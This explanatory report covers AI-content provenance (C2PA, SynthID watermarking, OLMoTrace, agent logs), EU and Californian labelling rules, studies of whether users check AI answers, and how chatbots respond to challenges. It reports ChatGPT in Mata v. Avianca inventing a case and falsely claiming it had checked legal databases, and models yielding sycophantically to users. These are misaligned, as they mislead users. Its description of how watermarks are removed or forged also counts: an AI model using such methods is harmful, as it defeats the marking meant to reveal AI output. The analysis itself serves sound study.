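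If someone alters the photo and leaves the manifest in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. If they delete the manifest or take a screenshot, the resulting image opens normally and nothing in it shows that there was ever a manifest. A missing manifest proves almost nothing, because most genuine photos never had one.

C2PA's partial remedy for a lost manifest is a "soft binding", a watermark in the image or a fingerprint calculated from how the image looks. Software can use it to find a copy of the manifest in an online database. Soft bindings survive moderate changes to the image, but recovery only works if somebody stored a copy, and a fingerprint can match the wrong image.

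### What happens after an upload

Platforms often compress and convert files, which can unintentionally remove a manifest. In October 2025, the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* described a test with an AI-generated video that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many viewers would miss it. The same year, the publication Indicator audited 516 AI-generated posts on several platforms and found labels on only about 30%.

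These tests measured what users could see, not whether the credentials survived. A platform can read a manifest, delete it and show its own label, or keep the manifest and show nothing. The visible label matters more to someone scrolling past the video, while the manifest matters more to a journalist who downloads it. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports TikTok's figure of more than 3 billion tagged videos, but without knowing how many AI videos went untagged, we can't tell how often the labelling works.

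### Watermarks made of word choices

Text copied from a chat window has no metadata to sign, but its wording can contain a watermark. In the general method described in Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a secret key biases the model's choice among words that would do equally well, and a detector with the key can later find the pattern.

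SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, does this with tournament sampling, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a simplified version with one round, the system combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, effectively at random. It then draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. After "the soup was", it might draw "hot" and "warm" and keep "warm" because "warm" scored 1 and "hot" scored 0. The real system runs many rounds with different scores.

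To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores. It needs the key but not the original prompt. In unmarked text, about half the tokens should score 1. In marked text, the proportion depends on how often the two candidates differ. If they are different tokens, at least one of them scores 1 three quarters of the time. If they are the same token, there is nothing to choose between, and the chance is still one half. When the candidates differ 40% of the time (an invented figure), the expected proportion is:

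0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

| Length of text | Expected 1s without a watermark | Expected 1s with this watermark | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | about 1 in 350 |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | less than 1 in 100 million |

The real system's many rounds give more evidence per token, but short texts are difficult for any method of this kind. A teacher who tested 10,000 human-written paragraphs of 200 tokens each and flagged every score of 120 or more would wrongly flag about 28 of them.

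The formula also shows that text with few alternatives gets a weak watermark. If a model is nearly certain of the next token, as it may be when giving a date or a dose, the two candidate tokens will usually be the same. So the details a user most wants to check may contribute least to the watermark.

Editing weakens the signal further. If someone rewrites half of a marked 200-token answer, the expected count falls from 120 to at most 110, a count that unmarked text reaches about 1 time in 11. It will often fall lower, because replacing a token also changes the scores of the next few. Infostart reports that translating a text into another language and back, or running it through an open model, removes the pattern. It says light rewriting does too, but that claim seems too strong for a long text.

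A strong watermark detection result is good evidence that most of a text came from a system using that watermark's key. It isn't proof, because someone who works out the watermark's pattern can forge it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev did this to several schemes by querying the watermarked model, for under $50, and could then add or remove the watermark with an average success rate above 80%. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text could be short or edited, or it could come from a model with a different watermark or none.

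Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a model wrote the answer, so a watermark on it gives her no new information. A watermark on a second source might help her, because if the article she consults carries the watermark of the same company's model, its agreement with the chatbot should reassure her less. But Marchal and colleagues, who work at SynthID's maker, point out that AI generation doesn't make content untrustworthy, and that people can mislead with genuine content, such as an old photo in a new context.

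### Searching the training text

When a model answers from its parameters, the source of a claim, if it has one, is somewhere in the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, lets users search that text for wording that also appears in an answer (Liu et al., 2025). It finds runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data, discards runs that are part of longer ones, and favours long runs of unusual words. It then retrieves documents containing those runs and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The whole process takes seconds, even across trillions of tokens.

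A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Suppose the model writes that "the bridge closes when the river rises above four metres", and OLMoTrace finds those words in a local newspaper. The model may have learned the rule from fifty other pages that put it differently, and would have written the same sentence without the newspaper article. To test for cause, researchers would have to remove the article, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, which is far too expensive to do for each answer. Some methods estimate the article's influence without retraining, but they don't provide a record of what happened either.

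Finding no match in the training data doesn't show that the model made the claim up. The model may have learned it from a page with different wording, or combined information from two pages. Searching for matches also requires the full training data, which Ai2 publishes for its own models but most large companies don't.

Even so, a match can be useful to a user who treats it as a lead. If the matching document is a joke or fiction, she has a reason to doubt the answer. If it is an engineer's report, she can read it and judge the claim on that evidence, whether or not the model learned from it.

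### Logs for answers that several agents assemble

None of these tools records how an AI system got from a question to an answer. Marchal and colleagues propose an infrastructure that would come closer to doing this when several AI agents pass work to one another. Each agent would have a verifiable credential, a signed identity record that might include its owner, its model version and the main data behind it. When one agent queried another, a log in a standard, unalterable format would store the exact query, its purpose and the first agent's credential. The second agent would return its data with a signature and a summary of how it produced the data, including which sources it used and how it weighted them.

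For the bridge, the log might show that a travel agent program asked a traffic agent about the road at 18:02, and that the traffic agent fetched the council's page at 18:03 and replied "closed". A common way to make such a log hard to alter is to include a hash of each entry in the next, so changing the 18:03 entry would break every later link. If the page carried yesterday's notice, an auditor could see where the mistake came from. That would help with the problem Hirsch and colleagues found in research systems, where facts lose the links to their sources as one agent hands work to another.

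A valid log of this kind proves which messages the agents signed and in what order. If the log includes the fetched page, it also proves what text the traffic agent had available, but not that the agent used it. The agent's signature on a summary of its own process shows only that the agent produced the summary.

If every agent must log every message, a missing entry suggests a fault or concealment, but if logging is voluntary, it may only mean that one agent belongs to a company outside the scheme. Marchal and colleagues also suggest that when two agents disagree, a third could examine both logs and decide between them. This could settle a dispute about which page was newer, though the decision would count for less if the third agent ran on the same model as one of the others.

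All of this is a proposal, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to scale. But it is the only one of the four approaches designed to record where a claim came from as the system produces it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mostly concerns the origin of files and text. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial (European Commission, *Article 50*). Organisations that publish deepfakes must visibly disclose that the content is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

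Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has also passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

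A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and has since confirmed that it is adequate. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. For most content, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all the legal criteria. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

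Plain text needs only one layer of marking. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the duty to watermark it starts above 200 tokens, so many chatbot replies will be too short to need a mark. A guide from the law firm DLA Piper, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), adds that providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check an article for a mark, even when the law requires a company to include one.

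California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in generated content, giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

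| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 in the EU, and the duties of AI providers in California |
| 2 December 2026 | EU marking duty for systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must let users inspect provenance data and must not knowingly strip it where they can avoid doing so |
| 2 February 2027 | EU code: signatories must make it possible to find the right watermark detector without trying each company's |
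| 1 January 2028 | California: new cameras and phones must offer to embed provenance data |

The Californian rule for platforms addresses the weakness found in the upload tests. The EU code calls for signatories to preserve existing marks when their AI systems transform a file, so it doesn't cover a social network that only compresses the file.

Neither law requires a company to record what evidence an answer was based on. The Commission's guidelines even exempt output from marking if it passes only between machines and no human sees it. That is sensible if the purpose is to prevent deception, but it means that a message from one agent to another saying the bridge is closed needs no mark.

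### How labels change what people believe

According to DLA Piper's guide, the code's labels are meant to show that content is artificial, not that it is trustworthy. Readers may confuse origin with trustworthiness. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

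The label lowered trust in true content. In a second experiment, people had assumed the AI wrote the whole headline. When they learned that it had only helped with something like style, the label no longer lowered their trust. This is a problem for the EU's standard icon, because publishers can comply by using the version with just the letters "AI", which leaves out the word that distinguishes generated from modified content.

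Gallegos, Shani and colleagues got a different result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some of them that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

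The two findings may be compatible. A headline gives no reasons, so the reader has little to judge it by except its source. An argument gives reasons that she can assess herself, and coming from a machine doesn't make them worse. If this is right, a label will matter most when an answer states a fact without giving reasons, which is also where it is least useful for telling true answers from false ones.

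Labels can affect unlabelled content too. Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without a warning. AI labels may not have the same effect, but if they do and platforms label only a third of AI posts, people could be more inclined to believe the rest. Detailed credentials can also mislead. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed people social media posts with provenance information. This information helped them doubt deceptive images, but when the credentials were incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest ones.

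Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that only 24% of respondents in nine countries had noticed an AI label on content in the past week, while 57% had seen AI-generated answers in search results.

### Records that identify people

A record of who made something can put that person in danger. If a protester films police violence and her phone signs the video with her name, the place and the time, the video becomes better evidence in court, but the police can also use the signature to identify her. Marchal and colleagues accept that tracking authors and identities along a chain of custody could enable surveillance, and call for designs that suit the context and put individual rights first.

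One reply is that most uses don't need a personal identity. A manifest can show that a model made an image with just the signature of the company that runs the model, so the user can stay anonymous. The EU code follows this approach. The passages that IPTC quotes encourage companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata or, if a user asks to include it, to keep it separate from the AI marking. California's law likewise bars detection tools from revealing personal provenance data.

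C2PA's guidance lets people redact an assertion that endangers them, such as a location, as long as the new manifest records the redaction. This protects a protester only if she removes the detail before the file reaches anyone hostile, and viewers then have less reason to believe she filmed the event where she claims. A newspaper could check her identity privately and sign the video in its own name. Viewers would then depend on the newspaper's word, much as they do when it quotes an anonymous source.

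These replies work well when the question is whether an AI made a file, but less well for the fuller records that Marchal and colleagues want, which would establish who created something, why and on whose authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, already expects AI agents to disclose the person they act for, including at every new interaction. The guidelines aren't binding, but an agent that followed them literally while contacting five clinics about an HIV test would give the patient's name to all five. A clinic could usually answer a general question just as well if it knew only that the agent had a real client and permission to ask.

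People also have good privacy reasons to leave credentials off their footage. If viewers start to distrust unsigned footage, a protester who removes her name from a video will lose credibility along with people who are hiding a fake.

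## Do people use the means of checking that they are given?

A link in an AI answer can help people catch a mistake only if somebody opens it. Researchers who recorded how often people open these links found much lower rates than researchers who asked people how often they do.

### What the browsers recorded

The strongest evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which draws on the browsing of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary.

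| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew had to infer clicks because it had only the address and time of each visit. It ran the same searches again in April and counted a click if the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page. This could miss some clicks, since Pew collected at most three links from each summary and some summaries had probably changed by then. It could also overcount, since a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results was counted as a click on the summary. But even if the method missed half the clicks, the true rate would be only about 2%.

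The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence that summaries discourage clicking. Google wrote a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit a website, while someone who types a full question may only want the answer. The two kinds of search might have led to different numbers of clicks even without summaries.

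People can also check an answer without clicking a link. They may already know enough to judge it, or may compare it with the ordinary results further down the page. Around two thirds of all the searches ended with the person searching Google again or going to another site without following a link, and some of those people may have been checking something. Although the 1% is a good measure of how often people used the links Google gave them, it is a poor measure of how often they checked by any means.

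### Twelve students told to judge accuracy

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed people using references in a laboratory study. They asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy, but did not mention the references to them. The questions included why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change.

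ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

How bad this is depends on whether the percentages are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they opened none for about seven answers in eight. The figures are rough either way, because there were only 12 students.

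Asking the students to evaluate accuracy should have encouraged checking, so people at home may well check less. But nothing depended on the students' judgments, and some presumably knew about leaves already. A patient with a worrying test result has more reason to open a source.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. The Digital News Report 2026, from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, is based on online surveys of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets in January and February (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishing trends for 2026*). Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source.

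Many readers will have seen a figure of 4% instead, which comes from the same survey in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). That figure is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the question was asked. Only 9% of those respondents used a chatbot for news, so the 4% amounts to a little under half of the people who did.

| Source of news | Always or often click through, share of all respondents | Always or often click through, share of the source's users |
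|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

In the right-hand column, chatbot users say they click through about as often as search users do. The large gap in the left-hand column exists mostly because few people use chatbots for news. In South Korea, 14% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 56% of those users said they click through always or often, which matches the 8% figure for all respondents.

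PPC Land wrongly reported the 4% as a finding about chatbot users, which makes them look about ten times less likely to click than they say they are. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* put the 4% in the same sentence as the share of active users who trust AI-generated news, although it gave the right base further down. The 4% also doesn't support Pew's 1%, because the 4% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of visits.

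The 42% figure is also an imperfect measure of checking. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. People who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in news, so they may click more than people who ask about tax or health. Many clicks are made for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% said they want more detail, while The Decoder reports that 44% want to verify the news and 43% want to find out about the source. Search and social media users were less likely to give those last two reasons.

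The institute's other survey this year, the Generative AI and News Report 2026, helps explain why people might not check AI answers, since many use AI to save time and checking takes time. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article on a Portuguese business news site, gives the survey's sample as 18,921 people in nine countries, interviewed between 14 August and 28 September. According to Simon, one of the report's authors, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. But when asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources do.

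In the Digital News Report, 33% of people who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. This may be a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar website, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the chatbot's own answers.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a study that the polling company Ipsos did for the Association of Online Publishers, which represents British publishers. In the study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search. Publishers lose readers and income when people stop at the AI answer, so the association has an interest in showing that few people click.

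Ipsos's 34% is still far above the 1% that Pew recorded for the same Google product. The country and the year differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Ipsos asked people what they would do, while Pew counted what people did on each visit. Someone who opens one summary link in every thirty searches could honestly tell a pollster that she clicks on such links.

Reeves also reports that about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. He thinks people become complacent as they get used to it. That may be right, but people who are content with its answers are also more likely to become daily users, and some daily users may have learned which questions it handles well.

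More worryingly, about a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the publisher, because its name was enough to satisfy them. But a respected name is little evidence that the page supports the claim.

### References that reassure without being opened

If people rarely open references, it matters how unopened references affect them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting the data. Their 4,927 participants, who were representative of American adults, each read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions about subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines.

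Some participants saw the answers with references and others saw them without. For those who saw references, Li and Aral also randomised whether the links were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

Invalid references raised trust and willingness to share as much as valid ones did. We would expect this if hardly anyone opened the references, because a broken link looks like a working one until someone clicks it. The increase was larger among people with less education.

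The experiment shows that the presence of a reference affected trust, but its quality didn't. A company that wants its users' trust therefore gains as much from a bad reference as from a good one, at least until someone discovers that the reference is bad. The experiment doesn't show that references made people believe false answers. The text stayed the same when the links changed, so an answer with a broken link could still have been true.

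Participants also trusted the same information less when they believed that AI had produced it, so people do bring some suspicion to AI answers, and references help remove it. Participants with greater trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a high click rate does not necessarily mean that people are reading carefully.

### When does a source stop someone accepting a wrong answer?

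Trust ratings only indirectly show what people do with a wrong answer. Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. Providing sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

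This result need not contradict Li and Aral's, because the participants had different tasks. Li and Aral's participants rated how much they trusted a text about a policy debate, and no single fact on a linked page would have told them what rating to give. Sunnie Kim's participants had to answer a question that had a correct answer, so a source could help them find it. Sources seem to reduce mistakes when people have a reason to use them, and otherwise seem mostly to reassure.

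An AI's explanation is a less reliable check than a source, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people judge whether claims were true, helped by either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. People given explanations were faster than those given passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem. People given both passages and explanations were no more accurate than those given only passages, perhaps because the explanations were easier to read.

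Some explanations do help people reject wrong AI answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted a wrong exit less often when an explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, and that accepting wrong answers isn't just a fixed weakness of human thinking.

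A maze route is easy to check because anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. Readers can't check a paragraph explaining why a drug is safe just by looking at it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the AI would make alone only when it lets them verify the AI's answer. A link that opens at the relevant sentence is easier to check in this way than a paragraph of reasoning.

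Warnings can also direct people's effort. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people compare products using either ordinary search or a language model. Those using the model were faster, but they relied on its wrong information when it made a mistake. In a second experiment, people noticed the mistakes substantially more often when colour-coded highlighting marked doubtful parts of the answer. Li and Aral tested similar highlighting and found that it lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence. So highlighting may help people find errors but also make them warier of answers that have none.

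### Is it a fault not to check?

If people weigh effort against gain, they are sometimes being sensible when they leave a link unopened. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the recycling centre closes (all the figures here are invented). The chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes on a drive. Checking the centre's website takes 4 minutes and saves at most 3 minutes on average.

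Average loss without a check = 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes

Cost of a check = 4 minutes

Over 100 such questions, she would lose 300 minutes by never checking and 400 by always checking, even if checking caught every mistake. So she isn't being careless if she gets in the car without checking. Checking would save her time only if the chance of error were above 4/30, or about 13%.

Now suppose the question is how many tablets she can take. The chance of error is still 10%, and reading the leaflet still takes 4 minutes, but a wrong answer would put her in bed for three days.

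| | Closing time | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrong answer | 30 minutes | 4,320 minutes |
| Average loss without a check | 3 minutes | 432 minutes |
| Cost of a check | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Chance of error above which checking pays | 13% | 0.09% |

She should check the dose unless the chatbot is wrong less than about once in a thousand times. A record of 99 right answers in 100 would be far too low for the tablets, though it would be good enough for the recycling centre. If the possible harm is permanent injury or death, measuring it in minutes makes little sense, and the case for checking is even stronger.

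Medical checks can also take much longer than 4 minutes, and they can fail. A leaflet won't tell her whether a mole is dangerous. If seeing a doctor takes two hours, and the doctor would catch 80% of the chatbot's mistakes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 120 / (0.8 × 4,320), or about 3.5%. That is still well below 10%, so she should go. But for someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic, or would have to pay for the visit, the check may take too much time or money even when it is badly needed, and it would be unfair to blame them for skipping it.

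People can check only the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the user with the recycling questions could tell which half of the chatbot's answers had an 18% chance of being wrong and which half had a 2% chance. If she checked only the riskier half, she would lose an average of 2.3 minutes per question, compared with 3 if she never checked and 4 if she always did. The highlighting in Spatharioti's experiment could help her identify the riskier answers. The invalid references in Li and Aral's study would make this harder, because they make an answer seem safer without making it more likely to be correct.

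Quicker checks also help. If a link took her straight to the sentence with the closing time, and reading it took 1 minute, checking every answer would be worth the time.

This arithmetic depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which users rarely know. Someone who assumes an error rate of 1% when the true rate is higher will skip checks she ought to make. A few early checks are therefore useful beyond the mistakes they catch, because they give her a first indication of the error rate.

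Whether it is reasonable to skip a check also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A person who skips a check on her own recycling trip harms nobody else, but a lawyer who files a brief without looking up its cases saves himself an hour by putting his client's case at risk. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were at fault for that reason, and would have been even if ChatGPT had usually been right.

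Pew's 1% averages searches about tablets with searches about film stars, and most searches are probably more like the recycling question than the dose question. So the figure alone isn't evidence that people are careless. A low rate of checking would be much more alarming if it held for questions about doses too.

### Do a few careful readers protect everyone else?

A defender of AI answers might reply that most people have never checked what they read. Few readers of an encyclopedia look up its footnotes, but the few who check them find mistakes, and other readers benefit too.

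For a shared page, the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose each reader has a 4% chance of checking a page, independently of the others. This 4% is an assumption and has nothing to do with the Reuters Institute's figure. The chance that at least one of 100 readers checks is:

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

An answer that a chatbot writes for one reader has only that reader to check it, so the chance is 4%.

| Readers of the same text | If 4% of readers check | If 1% of readers check |
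|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Real readers aren't fully independent. If only chemists can check a page about solvents, and no chemist visits it, a thousand readers are no more likely to catch an error than one. Readers may also skip checking because they assume somebody else has done it. Both problems make the shared page less safe than the table suggests, but it is still much safer than the private answer.

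The contrast is less simple when a chatbot repeats a mistake. If 100 people ask about the same drug and all get the same wrong dose, there is again a 98% chance that at least one of them checks. That person finds the mistake and takes the right dose, but the others don't hear about it, because there is no shared page where that person could leave a correction. Google's AI Overviews are in between, since many people may see much the same text, but readers can't edit it or leave a note for the next reader.

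The reply therefore works only if a checker's discovery reaches the other users. Suppose that 4% of readers check, half of those who check a wrong answer notice the mistake, and one in ten of those who notice it report it (the last two figures are also invented). Each reader then has a 0.2% chance of reporting the mistake. With 100 readers, the chance of at least one report is about 18%, and it takes about 2,000 readers to get back to 98%.

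A report also has to lead to a correction. The company needs a reporting channel that saves the question, the answer and the cited pages, because the chatbot may word its answer differently the next time and hide the fault. Someone then has to recognise when differently worded complaints are about the same mistake, judge whether they are right, and have the authority to fix the cause. The company also needs to tell people who already received the wrong dose. They have no reason to reopen an old conversation, so it isn't enough to add a correction there, as a newspaper can on the same page as an article.

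A "was this helpful?" button doesn't show whether users have checked the answer. Li and Aral showed some participants a percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. High percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it, although the researchers had picked the numbers at random. If most people who press the button haven't checked the answer, the score will mainly reflect how convincing the answer sounded, and later users will take it as a sign that others have checked.

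The person who finds a mistake also has little reason to report it. She spent 4 minutes checking the leaflet to protect herself from a wrong dose, and filling in a form would take another 4 minutes and help only strangers. Wikipedia gets many people to correct mistakes without pay, partly because they can see their corrections appear on the page. A chatbot company that wants the same help would at least have to show people that their reports changed something.

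## What happens when a user challenges an AI answer?

A user who thinks an AI answer is wrong can dispute it in the conversation, ask the company to correct it, or go to a regulator or a court. Disputing it in the conversation takes a few seconds, but the objection goes to the same model that gave the answer. Companies and courts can fix more, but they take much longer.

### Giving way and standing firm

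A chatbot can respond badly to an objection by giving way to the user regardless of the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy, or by standing by an error.

Sycophancy comes partly from training. Companies adjust their models using people's judgments of which answers are better, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues traced models' changes of answer when challenged to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too flattering.

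A chatbot can also confirm a false answer when a user challenges it, as ChatGPT did during *Mata v. Avianca*, an injured passenger's lawsuit against the airline. After Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of the cases cited in the passenger's brief, one of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was real. ChatGPT had invented the case, but it answered yes. When Schwartz asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and answered that it had double-checked and that the case was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases it had no access to. It also answered that the other cases were real. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a second lawyer and their firm $5,000.

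Schwartz presumably hoped to hear that the cases existed, so these replies may have reflected both a tendency to stand by earlier answers and a tendency to agree with the user. Searching either database would have given him a much better answer.

### Apologies that change nothing

ChatGPT's apology to Schwartz was fairly typical. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history. They then challenged each answer with scripted objections, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model classified the models' 32,340 replies.

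| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65.0% |
| The model softened it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with a different claim | 1.5% |

The replies were much more yielding in tone than in content. The model apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. Of these, 59% kept the original claim unchanged, compared with 68% of the replies without an apology, so an apology is only slight evidence that the model has changed its answer.

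On factual questions, models were usually right to keep their claims, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. With so few wrong answers, the study can't show how well models respond when a user has found a real mistake. The researchers also sent objections whether or not the answer warranted one.

When users challenged health advice, 57% of the replies referred them to an outside authority such as a doctor, as did 49% of the replies to challenges about legal advice. Such a referral could be a chatbot's most useful response to a challenge, since it directs the user to someone who can judge the objection. Only 12% of all replies named a specific source as evidence, though the models had no web access.

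The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. The percentages are approximate, because even two human experts agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of the cases they both examined. They agreed more often when deciding only whether the model had broadly kept or dropped its claim.

### Why a challenge has to discriminate

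A model that changes its answer when challenged can be correcting an error or just deferring to the user, and researchers have often counted both in the same way. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions from seven tasks, then asked them "are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and Alnasser and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 17% on average, which means that many of the changes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

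SycEval, a 2025 test, measured a sycophancy rate of about 58% on mathematical and medical questions. But *PARROT* (2025) notes that in most of these cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026) objects that a test like this counts a model as sycophantic even when it corrects itself after a valid challenge.

A user who doesn't know the right answer needs to know whether a chatbot changes wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right (all figures here are invented). The user challenges every answer, and the chatbot revises 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones.

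| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Kept | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Only 12 of the 44 revised answers (27%) were originally wrong. The user already knew that a fifth of all answers were wrong, so she learns very little from a revision. The answers that the AI leaves unchanged are right 86% of the time, only slightly better than the 80% for all answers. If she accepts every revision, she ends up with 60 right answers instead of 80, even if every revised wrong answer becomes right.

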